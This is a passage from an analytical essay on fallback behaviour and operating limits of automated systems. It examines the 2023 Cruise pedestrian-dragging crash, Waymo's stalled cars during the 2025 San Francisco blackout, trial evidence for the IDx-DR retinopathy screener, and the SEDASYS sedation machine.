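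Simply excluding stopped school buses from the ODD would have achieved very little. The car would still have had to recognise the bus, and its fallback would normally have been to stop. The cars in the recall were already stopping, but they failed when they started moving again. In the earlier model of risk, failures like this increase *a*, the rate of harm inside the domain.

Restricting where cars may drive can keep them away from junctions where police plan to direct traffic. Waymo could, for example, keep its cars away from a stadium on match days. But it cannot know in advance where traffic lights will fail or cars will collide. Officials in California can declare an emergency zone for the cars to avoid, but an officer who has just stepped into a junction after a crash has more urgent things to do than arrange one.

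A restriction on where a car may drive can conflict with a police officer's instructions. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, asks what happens if police direct a Waymo car onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. The car must either leave its permitted area or disobey the officer. Waymo could program it to stop and call for help, but it might then block the road that the officer is trying to clear.

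## When stopping is the wrong response: Cruise in 2023 and the San Francisco power cut

A car that stops and calls for help has done what its designers intended, even if it blocks a road the police are trying to clear. Every restricted domain relies on a fallback like this for when a machine crosses the boundary or meets something inside it that it cannot handle. German law requires a driverless car to stop in the safest possible place, and some medical devices return control to the patient. In the earlier model of risk, better detection helps little if the fallback itself does harm.

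A self-driving car's usual fallback is called a minimal risk condition. The name is misleading because, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the remaining risk need not be the lowest available. He also notes that J3016, the standard that defines the term, disclaims any role in safety. The definition covers only the risk of a crash, but a stationary car can delay an ambulance without being hit. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum level of safety to the definition, so that a stop that was too dangerous would not qualify.

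### The Cruise crash, second by second

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, one of its taxis was waiting at a red light with no passengers, in the lane nearest the kerb. A Nissan with a human driver was in the next lane. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then began to cross the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal.

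Cruise later hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to establish what happened. Koopman combined Exponent's timings with those in a companion report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Time zero in the table is when the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
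| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her beneath it | Up to 7.7 mph |
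| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet | 0 |

The woman survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Several things went wrong before the fallback began. The Cruise car kept speeding up while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before the car reached her. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The paths the software had predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide. When the Nissan threw her into the Cruise car's path, the software took half a second to command braking. Exponent found that the car would not have hit her if it had braked immediately.

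The car then stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, so it moved to clear the lane, which is sensible after a scrape between two cars. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong.

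The car's body hid much of the woman from its lidar, the sensors that measure distance with laser light. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Her body held the car back and made its left front wheel spin, which ended the manoeuvre early. The car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

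Exponent found no failure of hardware or software. Koopman therefore looks for functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in what a design can handle rather than defects in its implementation. The biggest gap was in the fallback. The car had braked because its software treated an unidentified obstacle as possibly a person, but it then moved off without establishing where that person had gone. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

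Koopman proposes that after a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath, and that it should wait briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that Cruise's engineers may have designed the cars to clear the lane quickly because the public had criticised the company when its cars kept stopping and blocking streets.

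In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Waymo says its cars are also designed to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not an assistant has confirmed it. Pulling over is safe only if the software can detect a person under the car, which Cruise's could not do.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 because their collision detection subsystem could wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash (NHTSA, 2023). The remedy was a software update, which Cruise installed in its supervised test fleet.

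### What Cruise left out

The engineering failure was over within nine seconds, but Cruise went weeks without disclosing it. At 3:45 the next morning, someone wrote in the company's crisis chat that the car had moved forward with the woman beneath it. Cruise met the California DMV later that day, and the DMV says nobody told it about the dragging. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played or tried to play a video in its meetings with regulators, but that poor connections kept some of them from seeing the dragging and Cruise's staff did not mention it aloud.

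Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA, although more than 100 of its employees knew about it by the time of these discussions. However, city officials saw the full video on 3 October and discussed the dragging with Cruise, which makes a plan to hide it from everyone less likely. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead. But Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients include Cruise and GM, and Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

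The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that the stated reasons included its failure to disclose the dragging. Koopman thinks this failure, more than the crash, was arguably why Cruise had to shut down its service. If so, the suspension is poor evidence of how dangerous the fallback was, since another company with the same software might have reported the crash fully and kept its permits.

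The omission still mattered for safety. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. A regulator who heard only that would have thought the fallback had worked, and would have had no reason to ask for a different one.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars stayed where they were, unlike Cruise's two years earlier. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. The cars also sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller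 power cuts.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid driverless rides. A car that has asked for confirmation waits, usually briefly, until an assistant answers. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

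Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them spent time in the affected area, and Waymo recorded 1,593 stops there of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused taxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

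The city's records show what the stops did to other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists three cases that affected the fire department:

- A Waymo car blocked traffic near the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it so that more crews could get through.
- Another stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed it by 40 minutes.
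- A third blocked a fire crew on its way to a different fire, while a dispatcher waited on hold to ask Waymo to remove the car.

City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars from 2 p.m. to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that busy staff recorded only some of the incidents, and that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

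Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Judging by Waymo's account, that seems right. Waiting for an answer is a reasonable precaution for one uncertain car, and the failure came from so many cars waiting at once.

Smith questions whether such a car should count as Level 4. It does if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. But if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he argues that Level 3 may be the better classification, because the system depends on a person to resolve the situation.

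### A queue with no faulty car in it

Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout and each sends a request after every five minutes of driving, which makes 160 requests a minute. Waymo has 70 assistants on duty. If each request takes 40 seconds, they can clear 105 a minute, so the queue at first grows by 55 a minute. After two minutes, 110 cars are waiting.

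The queue eventually levels off because waiting cars send no new requests. This happens when 525 cars are still driving and together send 105 requests a minute. At any moment the other 275, a third of the fleet, are blocking the road, each for an average of about 2.6 minutes, although every car and every assistant is working as planned. The real result could easily be worse, because a stopped car also holds up the cars behind it.

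On an ordinary day, the same cars might send 20 requests a minute. That would keep about 13 assistants busy on average, and seldom more than 25 if the requests were independent, so 70 assistants would seem far more than necessary. But requests are not independent when a fire at one substation puts out the traffic lights at hundreds of junctions, and months of quick answers on ordinary days would be almost no evidence of how quickly assistants could answer that evening.

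Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives 70 as the number on duty worldwide in February 2026, for about 3,000 vehicles. The example assigns all 70 to one city, which is a generous assumption.

The earlier model of risk treats *c*, the rate of harm in fallback, as fixed, but in a blackout *c* rises with the number of cars that fall back together. Other drivers can steer around one taxi stopped at a dark junction, but several taxis can block the junction and leave an ambulance with no other route.

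### More assistants, or fewer requests

The company in the example would need 107 assistants to keep up with 160 requests a minute. Alternatively, it could keep 70 and either cut the average answer time from 40 seconds to 26 or cut requests by slightly more than a third. The extra 37 assistants would have little to do on most days, so a company has a financial reason not to employ them. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance. A rule could require enough capacity for a stated emergency, such as half a city's lights failing at once.

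Waymo has responded mainly by reducing the number of requests from its cars. It can now tell cars that their region has a blackout, which lets them cross dark junctions with fewer checks. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many staff it had added. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo has also created a kind of triage for operational problems.

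Triage could help a great deal, because some requests are more urgent than others. Smith observed that some Waymo cars were blocking others, so the order in which requests are answered matters as well as the speed. If ten taxis are stopped in a line, the rest can't move until the first gets an answer.

Emergency crews need a direct line to the companies. According to KQED, a California law requires companies, from July 2026, to staff a telephone line on which crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. This would have prevented the dispatcher's 53-minute wait, but not necessarily the ambulance's 40-minute delay, because the fire department says remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car. Remote staff also cannot help if the mobile network fails along with the power. Waymo says its cars can then drive on safely until they find a place to pull over.

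### Withdrawing the fleet early

In the example, the assistants can keep up with 525 cars. If the company took 275 of its 800 cars off the road before the requests surged, no lasting queue would form. Hiring 37 more assistants would have the same effect.

It is difficult to recall the fleet in time. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Cars returning to a depot have to cross the same dark junctions as cars with passengers. Waymo had begun to bring some cars back at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power. If it had recalled the whole fleet then, most of the cars might have been parked before the streets filled up. But a policy of recalling cars that early would leave passengers without taxis in every small power cut, including those that the cars handle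 well.

Stopped cars can also cause problems at events that are more predictable than a fire. On 4 July 2026, crowds came to see fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. In a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), the mayor wrote that driverless cars got stuck in traffic lanes, blocked key streets and trapped shuttle buses. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. According to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026), Waymo said that several cars had run out of battery in the heavy traffic, and tow trucks removed them.

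The mayor has an interest in blaming the taxis, since KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* reports that the public questioned the city's own planning for the crowds. But Waymo knew the date and the place, so it could have barred its cars from the area at that time, or at least those with low batteries, without its software having to recognise anything. The letter asks the state to make companies prove, before deployment, that they can cope with large crowds and changing traffic patterns. San Francisco's transport agency similarly wants companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to test those plans in joint exercises with the city.

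### Which fallback to choose

Cruise's car should not have moved, whereas it would often have been better for Waymo's stopped cars to move. Any single default would therefore be wrong in some situations. The obvious remedy is to give a car several fallbacks and let it choose one.

Suppose a car has hit something that it cannot identify. Let p be the chance that a person is underneath, H the harm of driving with a person there, and W the harm of waiting in the lane until an assistant has looked. The car should stay put if p × H is greater than W, which means p is above W/H. Let H be 1,000. On a quiet city street, W might be 1, so the threshold is 0.1%. On a freeway, where another vehicle may hit the stopped car from behind, W might be 50, which raises the threshold to 5%. If the car estimates p at 2%, it should stay still on the street and pull over on the freeway.

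The rule is only as good as the estimate of p. Software that has classified the collision as a side impact may estimate p as close to zero and pull over on either road. A cruder rule would have protected the woman better: if a car has struck anything that might be a person, it stays still until a human has looked. This rule requires no more certainty than Cruise's car needed to brake initially. However, it would leave some cars standing in fast traffic after they hit a cardboard box.

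If a Waymo car stops on a fast road, a specially trained assistant can prompt it to move at 2 mph from the lane next to the shoulder onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this outside training.

Choosing among fallbacks requires some of the judgement that the restriction was meant to avoid. A car falls back when its software has failed to make sense of its surroundings, but selecting the right fallback requires some understanding of those surroundings. Still, deciding whether to stay or move takes much less understanding than driving through the scene, and designers can settle many cases, but not all, in advance by asking which mistake would be worse. For example, if a car has hit an unidentified object in a tunnel filling with smoke, there are strong reasons for it to stay and to leave, and designers may not have decided which should prevail.

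Waymo's remedy for blackouts moves the judgement to a different person. Previously, an assistant looked at a junction and told one car whether to go. Now somebody marks a whole region as being without power, and the cars in it proceed with fewer checks. This removes most of the queue of requests, and whoever marks the region can get information from the power company that cameras can't provide. Whether it makes the junctions safer depends on how often assistants used to stop cars from making mistakes. A mistake in marking the region would also affect every car in it at once. If power returned to half the region before the mark was removed, hundreds of cars would approach working lights with the setting for dark ones.

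## An eye-screening system that diagnoses without a doctor

Screening for diabetic eye disease is probably the strongest case for restricting where a machine may operate instead of giving it judgement, partly because a medical test that gives no result usually leaves time to arrange another. A driverless taxi that stops because its software can't resolve a situation can be holding up an ambulance within minutes.

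Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It usually progresses slowly, and early treatment can prevent much of the blindness it causes. But fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects the disease from photographs without a clinician reading them. It was the first autonomous diagnostic system of this kind the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore.

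### What the limits leave out

A member of the clinic's staff photographs each eye twice. One program checks the quality of the pictures, and if they are too poor, the software gives no diagnosis. Otherwise, several detectors look for signs of retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Another program combines their findings into one answer, which is whether the software detected more than mild retinopathy. That category includes swelling at the centre of the retina.

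Each limit removes a decision the software would otherwise have to make. The limits come from the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* (2018), which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in full, and from the contraindications listed in Review of Optometry's *Artificial intelligence takes on diabetic retinopathy*. De Novo is the FDA's route for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk.

| Limit | Question the software does not face |
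|---|---|
| Adults, aged 22 or over in the trial | Whether evidence from adults holds for a child's eyes |
| Diabetes already diagnosed | Whether the patient has diabetes |
| No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Whether known disease is getting worse |
| No lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters (drifting specks) | What is causing a symptom, and how urgent it is |
| No earlier laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye | Whether a mark is disease or a trace of treatment |
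| Not pregnant | How fast the disease might progress before the next test |
| One camera model, the Topcon NW400 | How to adjust for the pictures other cameras take |
| Trained operator | How to make up for badly aimed photographs |
| Two possible findings, or no result | Which treatment to give, and when |

The next step is also fixed. The clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist after a positive result and repeats the test in 12 months after a negative one, according to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*. If there is no result, the clinic should retest or refer the patient immediately. The software never has to weigh one patient's interests against another's. It is much closer to van Wynsberghe and Robbins's example of a program that can only play Go than a self-driving car on any city street is.

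The software can enforce the limit on image quality, but a photograph does not show whether a patient is pregnant or has recently seen floaters. Staff have to ask, so most of these limits depend on people. Tesla's limits on Autopilot also depended on people, and drivers used it on unsuitable roads.

Restricting the question also leaves other diseases undetected. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them received a negative result. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six had glaucoma. An eye specialist who saw the sign would probably have mentioned it. The FDA relies on warnings that the device does not screen for glaucoma, and patients still need complete eye examinations at 40 and 60, according to Drug Discovery and Development. But a patient who tests negative may think her eyes are healthy.

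### The trial of 900 patients

The trial enrolled 900 patients at ten American primary care practices between January and July 2017. The patients had diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy, so the trial closely matched the domain that the FDA later authorised. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before, and they received four hours of training.

During the same visit, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional pictures of each patient's retina and scanned it to measure its thickness. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures by majority vote without knowing the software's output. The software therefore had to match experts who had better images. IDx funded the trial, but an independent contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

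Both the software and the experts produced a result for 819 patients. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustments, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) was 90.7%. It detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%.

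Of the 852 patients the experts had graded, 819 (96.1%) had usable images. The FDA's summary gives the same percentage, but one passage lists 38 failures instead of 33, which would lower the share to 95.6%. Another 40 patients had no expert grade. If the experts had disagreed with the software on all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

The measured sensitivity and specificity exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%. However, the statistical test was designed only to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which it did comfortably. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% target.

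This is still much better evidence than makers of driverless cars usually have. Retinopathy was common among the patients, so 900 were enough to measure the error rates reasonably well, whereas 50,000 miles of test driving reveal very little about rare injuries.

### How a positive result changes its meaning

A clinic can follow every limit and still find that a positive result means something different from what it meant in the trial. The chance that a positive result is right depends on prevalence, the share of patients tested who have the disease:

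chance = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients in each of two clinics.

| | 24% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease, positive result | 209 | 44 |
| Have the disease, negative result | 31 | 6 |
| Do not have it, positive result | 71 | 88 |
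| Do not have it, negative result | 689 | 862 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 75% | 33% |
| Chance that a negative result is right | 96% | 99% |

A doctor in the first clinic can tell a patient who tests positive that she probably has the disease. In the second clinic, a patient who tests positive probably does not have it, but she still needs an examination. A doctor there who relied on the FDA's summary, which gives a 73% chance of disease based on the trial's raw counts, would alarm most of these patients unnecessarily.

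The trial's prevalence was 24% partly because, midway through, the researchers began to seek out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. Of the 500 patients recruited without this step, 97 (19.4%) had the disease. At that prevalence, about 69% of positive results would be correct. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the prevalence they found as that of a representative sample, which seems too strong.

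Screening can itself reduce prevalence. Suppose the first clinic refers everybody with a positive result and retests only the other 720 patients a year later. Of these, 31 (4.3%) had the disease at the first test. Unless many others have developed it since, the prevalence among the retested patients is close to that in the second column, even though the clinic has used the device only within its indication.

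Retesting, which the FDA treats as a safeguard against missed disease, may also help those 31 patients less than it seems. In a separate study, operators tested 24 patients ten times each, and 23 of the patients got the same result every time. If the software misses a patient once, it may therefore miss her again unless her eyes have changed. Retesting catches missed disease mainly because the disease becomes easier to detect as it gets worse.

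### Rejected photographs in Thailand, India and Germany

Google learned from its own screening system how much the setting matters. Nurses in Thailand had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to specialists elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks, according to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*. Google's system was supposed to give an answer in less than ten minutes.

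For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the system in use at 11 Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes and spent time trying to retake or edit them. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

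The software was right not to diagnose from pictures it could not read reliably, but the fallback, a referral, was a far greater burden on these patients than on somebody who lives near an eye hospital. A later, larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), covered 7,651 Thai patients up to March 2020. The clinics referred 31.5% of them because of eye disease, unusable images or poor eyesight. As a precaution, specialists also read every image, so the system was not yet diagnosing alone.

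Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it on a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites. The software could not grade 20.9% of the images for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for human experts. Among patients over 60, it could not grade 32.5%. In gradable images, it detected 97.0% of severe or advanced cases, and the grades it gave the rest still led to a referral. That is a strong result, although many of the researchers worked for Google and the sample left out images on which the experts could not agree.

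IDx-DR has had similar trouble with images. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on its use with 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Only 63.4% got a result. Staff could not obtain images for 10.5%, and the software rejected the images of the other 26.1%.

This is far below the American trial's 96.1%, but the procedures were different. The American operators could retake rejected pictures, and after three failures they gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils. The German researchers allowed neither retakes nor drops. In the American trial, 64.7% of patients needed only one attempt, which is almost the same as the German figure. The patients also differed, since the German study excluded nobody with diabetes who agreed to take part. Even so, the comparison suggests that retakes and drops contribute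 a great deal to the device's performance. A clinic that skips them to save time is using the device under conditions the trial did not test.

In the German hospital, the software rejected 46.9% of the pictures a medical student took on the first day. By the fourth day it rejected none, but after a 196-day break it rejected 18.8%. These results come from only one student, but they suggest that staff who use the camera only occasionally may need more than one training session.

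### When a doctor goes outside the indication

Section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets doctors use devices off-label, but only when they have a genuine relationship with the patient. A doctor may therefore use Digital Diagnostics' software on a teenager, even though the company may not advertise it for that age group. She can still be liable for malpractice if the decision is careless.

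Suppose a 19-year-old with diabetes lives a day's travel from the nearest eye specialist. His doctor might reasonably decide that a test unproven at his age is better than none. But she would have some reason to trust a positive result less than usual, because a false alarm might be more likely in someone so young. In the trial, specificity was higher in patients over 65, probably because younger people have a more reflective membrane over the retina, which the software can mistake for fatty deposits.

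A pregnant woman in the same town presents a different problem, because retinopathy can progress very rapidly during pregnancy. The software may correctly find no disease in March, but that result could be out of date by June. If her doctor uses the device anyway, the doctor must tell her to retest sooner than the usual 12 months.

In both cases, the doctor again has to make the judgement that the limits had removed. She can judge well how hard the journey would be for her patient, but she often cannot check the diagnosis, because the device is meant for clinics where nobody can read a retinal image. She may also lose some legal protection. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that the manufacturer, not the clinician, assumes contractual liability, but a manufacturer has little reason to accept it for patients it told clinics not to screen.

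### Changing the software after authorisation

Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022. In such a plan, a device's maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results the new version must achieve, and it assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can release any change that fits the plan without a new submission. This is a compromise between requiring a full review for every update, which might lead the maker to leave known faults in place, and allowing any change, which would soon make the trial weak evidence of how the device performs.

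IDx-DR was authorised too early to have a predetermined plan for changes, so the FDA instead required a protocol defining how large a change had to be before the company needed to apply again. One application for an update took 181 days across 2020 and 2021, and the 510k Database records no predetermined plan for it.

Choosing the limits in such a plan is harder than it looks, because an update can make the software more accurate but give fewer patients a result. For version 2.3 of IDx-DR, the company reran the software on data from 850 participants in the original trial, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Sensitivity rose from 87.37% to 87.69% and specificity from 89.53% to 90.07%. But the share of patients who got a result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%, so about one more patient in every 85 would have received none.

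A plan that set minimum values only for sensitivity and specificity would have allowed this change, and might even have let a maker improve both figures by rejecting every difficult photograph. The plan therefore also needs a limit on rejections, ideally with a separate one for older patients, whose photographs fail more often. Old trial images are convenient for testing whether a new version matches the previous one, but they cannot show how it will perform on photographs from a badly lit clinic that opened last year.

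### Who chose the errors

The software's designers have to decide in advance how much evidence of disease is enough for a positive result. Requiring less evidence catches more disease but causes more false alarms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024) reports a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 68.5% for IDx-DR, compared with 88.0% and 94.7% for another program, RetCAD.

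If both programs kept these rates among 1,000 patients of whom 24% had the disease, IDx-DR would miss about 10 cases and wrongly refer 239 people. RetCAD would miss 29 and wrongly refer 40. IDx-DR would find 19 more patients with the disease but would also make 199 more unnecessary referrals, about ten for each additional patient found. It would therefore be the better choice only if missing a patient is more than about ten times as bad as making an unnecessary referral.

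The best threshold for referral can differ between places. The FDA reasoned that a false alarm poses no significant risk, because people with diabetes should have an eye examination every year anyway. That argument is persuasive where people can get an examination. In a Thai district where a referral means losing a day's wages, or where unnecessary referrals delay treatment for people who are going blind, the same threshold could do more harm than good. Brant and colleagues accept that institutions may need different trade-offs, depending on their resources.

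The company and the FDA discussed the accuracy targets before the trial began. With a target of 85% sensitivity, the software could miss 15 of every 100 people with the disease and still pass. Setting this target was a moral judgement as well as a statistical one, and the authorities were able to take their time over it and publish their reasons. But according to the FDA's summary, the application contained no specific information on the perspectives of patients, who may lose their sight if the software misses the disease.

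The main argument for accepting some errors was that the system would improve access, and some evidence suggests that it does. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 patients of Johns Hopkins Medicine. They found that autonomous screening was associated with more at-risk patients going on to see an eye specialist, though differences between the patients or their clinics could partly explain this. AAFP's *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review for family doctors, notes that nobody yet knows whether better detection leads to earlier treatment or less loss of vision.

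Restricting the system to one camera also reduces access, because clinics that cannot afford the camera cannot offer the test. Digital Diagnostics has developed a version for a cheaper, handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina. The original results might not apply to this version, so the company funded a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Until a version like this is authorised, the restriction protects patients from an untested combination of camera and software but leaves some without a test.

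## Automated sedation and insulin delivery

Unlike an eye-screening system, which only photographs patients, a device that delivers a drug changes the patient as it works. A patient who starts inside its operating domain can be outside it ten minutes later because of the drug. This risk lasted for minutes with SEDASYS, a machine that sedated people for endoscopy, but it is continuous with an automated insulin pump, even while the patient sleeps.

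### How SEDASYS controlled the dose

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, designed SEDASYS to give propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. A small dose leaves a patient drowsy but able to respond, while a larger one produces general anaesthesia, in which the patient may stop breathing. The drug's American label therefore allows only people trained in general anaesthesia to give it. Ethicon wanted doctors and nurses without that training to give it with the machine's help.

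The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) describes how the machine worked. It measured blood oxygen, heart rate, breathing and blood pressure. It also tested responsiveness by playing a request and vibrating a handset, and the patient had to press a button in reply. The control loop had four main parts:

1. The medical team entered a dose rate, initially no more than 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The machine gave a starting dose over three minutes and then continued at the entered rate.
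2. The team had to wait three minutes between increases, and the size of an increase depended on how the patient was responding to the handset.
3. If blood oxygen fell to 92%, or breathing became too slow, the machine warned the team and paused the propofol. It restarted at a lower rate once the reading recovered.
4. If oxygen fell to 85%, or the patient stopped breathing, the machine stopped the propofol until the team restarted it by hand.

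When heart rate or blood pressure was abnormal, the machine sounded an alarm and left the doctor to find the cause, without changing the dose. Low blood pressure can come from a reflex reaction to the procedure, in which case cutting the sedative may be the wrong treatment. Ethicon had automated a response only where a measurement was a fairly reliable sign of too much propofol.

The team could also press a button to give an uncomfortable patient an extra 0.25 milligrams of propofol per kilogram, an amount the machine would take more than three minutes to give at its maximum initial rate. The only firm limit was a 90-second wait between extra doses, so pressing the button as often as possible could add about 167 micrograms per kilogram per minute, more than twice the maximum initial rate. During an alarm for low oxygen or stopped breathing, the machine warned against an extra dose but still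 allowed it. Teams used the button in 77% of the colonoscopies in the main trial, and it supplied 27% of the propofol, so the automatic limits covered much less of the dosing than one would expect from the control loop alone.

### The trial of 1,000 patients

Ethicon ran its main trial at eight sites in 2007. Researchers randomly assigned 1,000 patients to SEDASYS or to the usual sedation, midazolam and an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction.

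The main measure combined how far a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90% with how long it stayed there. A patient who spent 30 seconds at 85% would score 150 (5 percentage points × 30 seconds).

| | Colonoscopy, SEDASYS | Colonoscopy, usual sedation | Upper endoscopy, SEDASYS | Upper endoscopy, usual sedation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
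| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Average minutes to recover | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The difference in low-oxygen scores was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. When a patient's oxygen level fell, SEDASYS automatically raised the flow of supplementary oxygen from 2 litres a minute to as many as 12, whereas staff in the other group only had to give at least 2. Since similar numbers of patients stopped breathing in both groups, the extra oxygen may explain much of the benefit. Patients benefit whatever the cause, but the difference in scores does not show that the machine kept them at the right depth of sedation.

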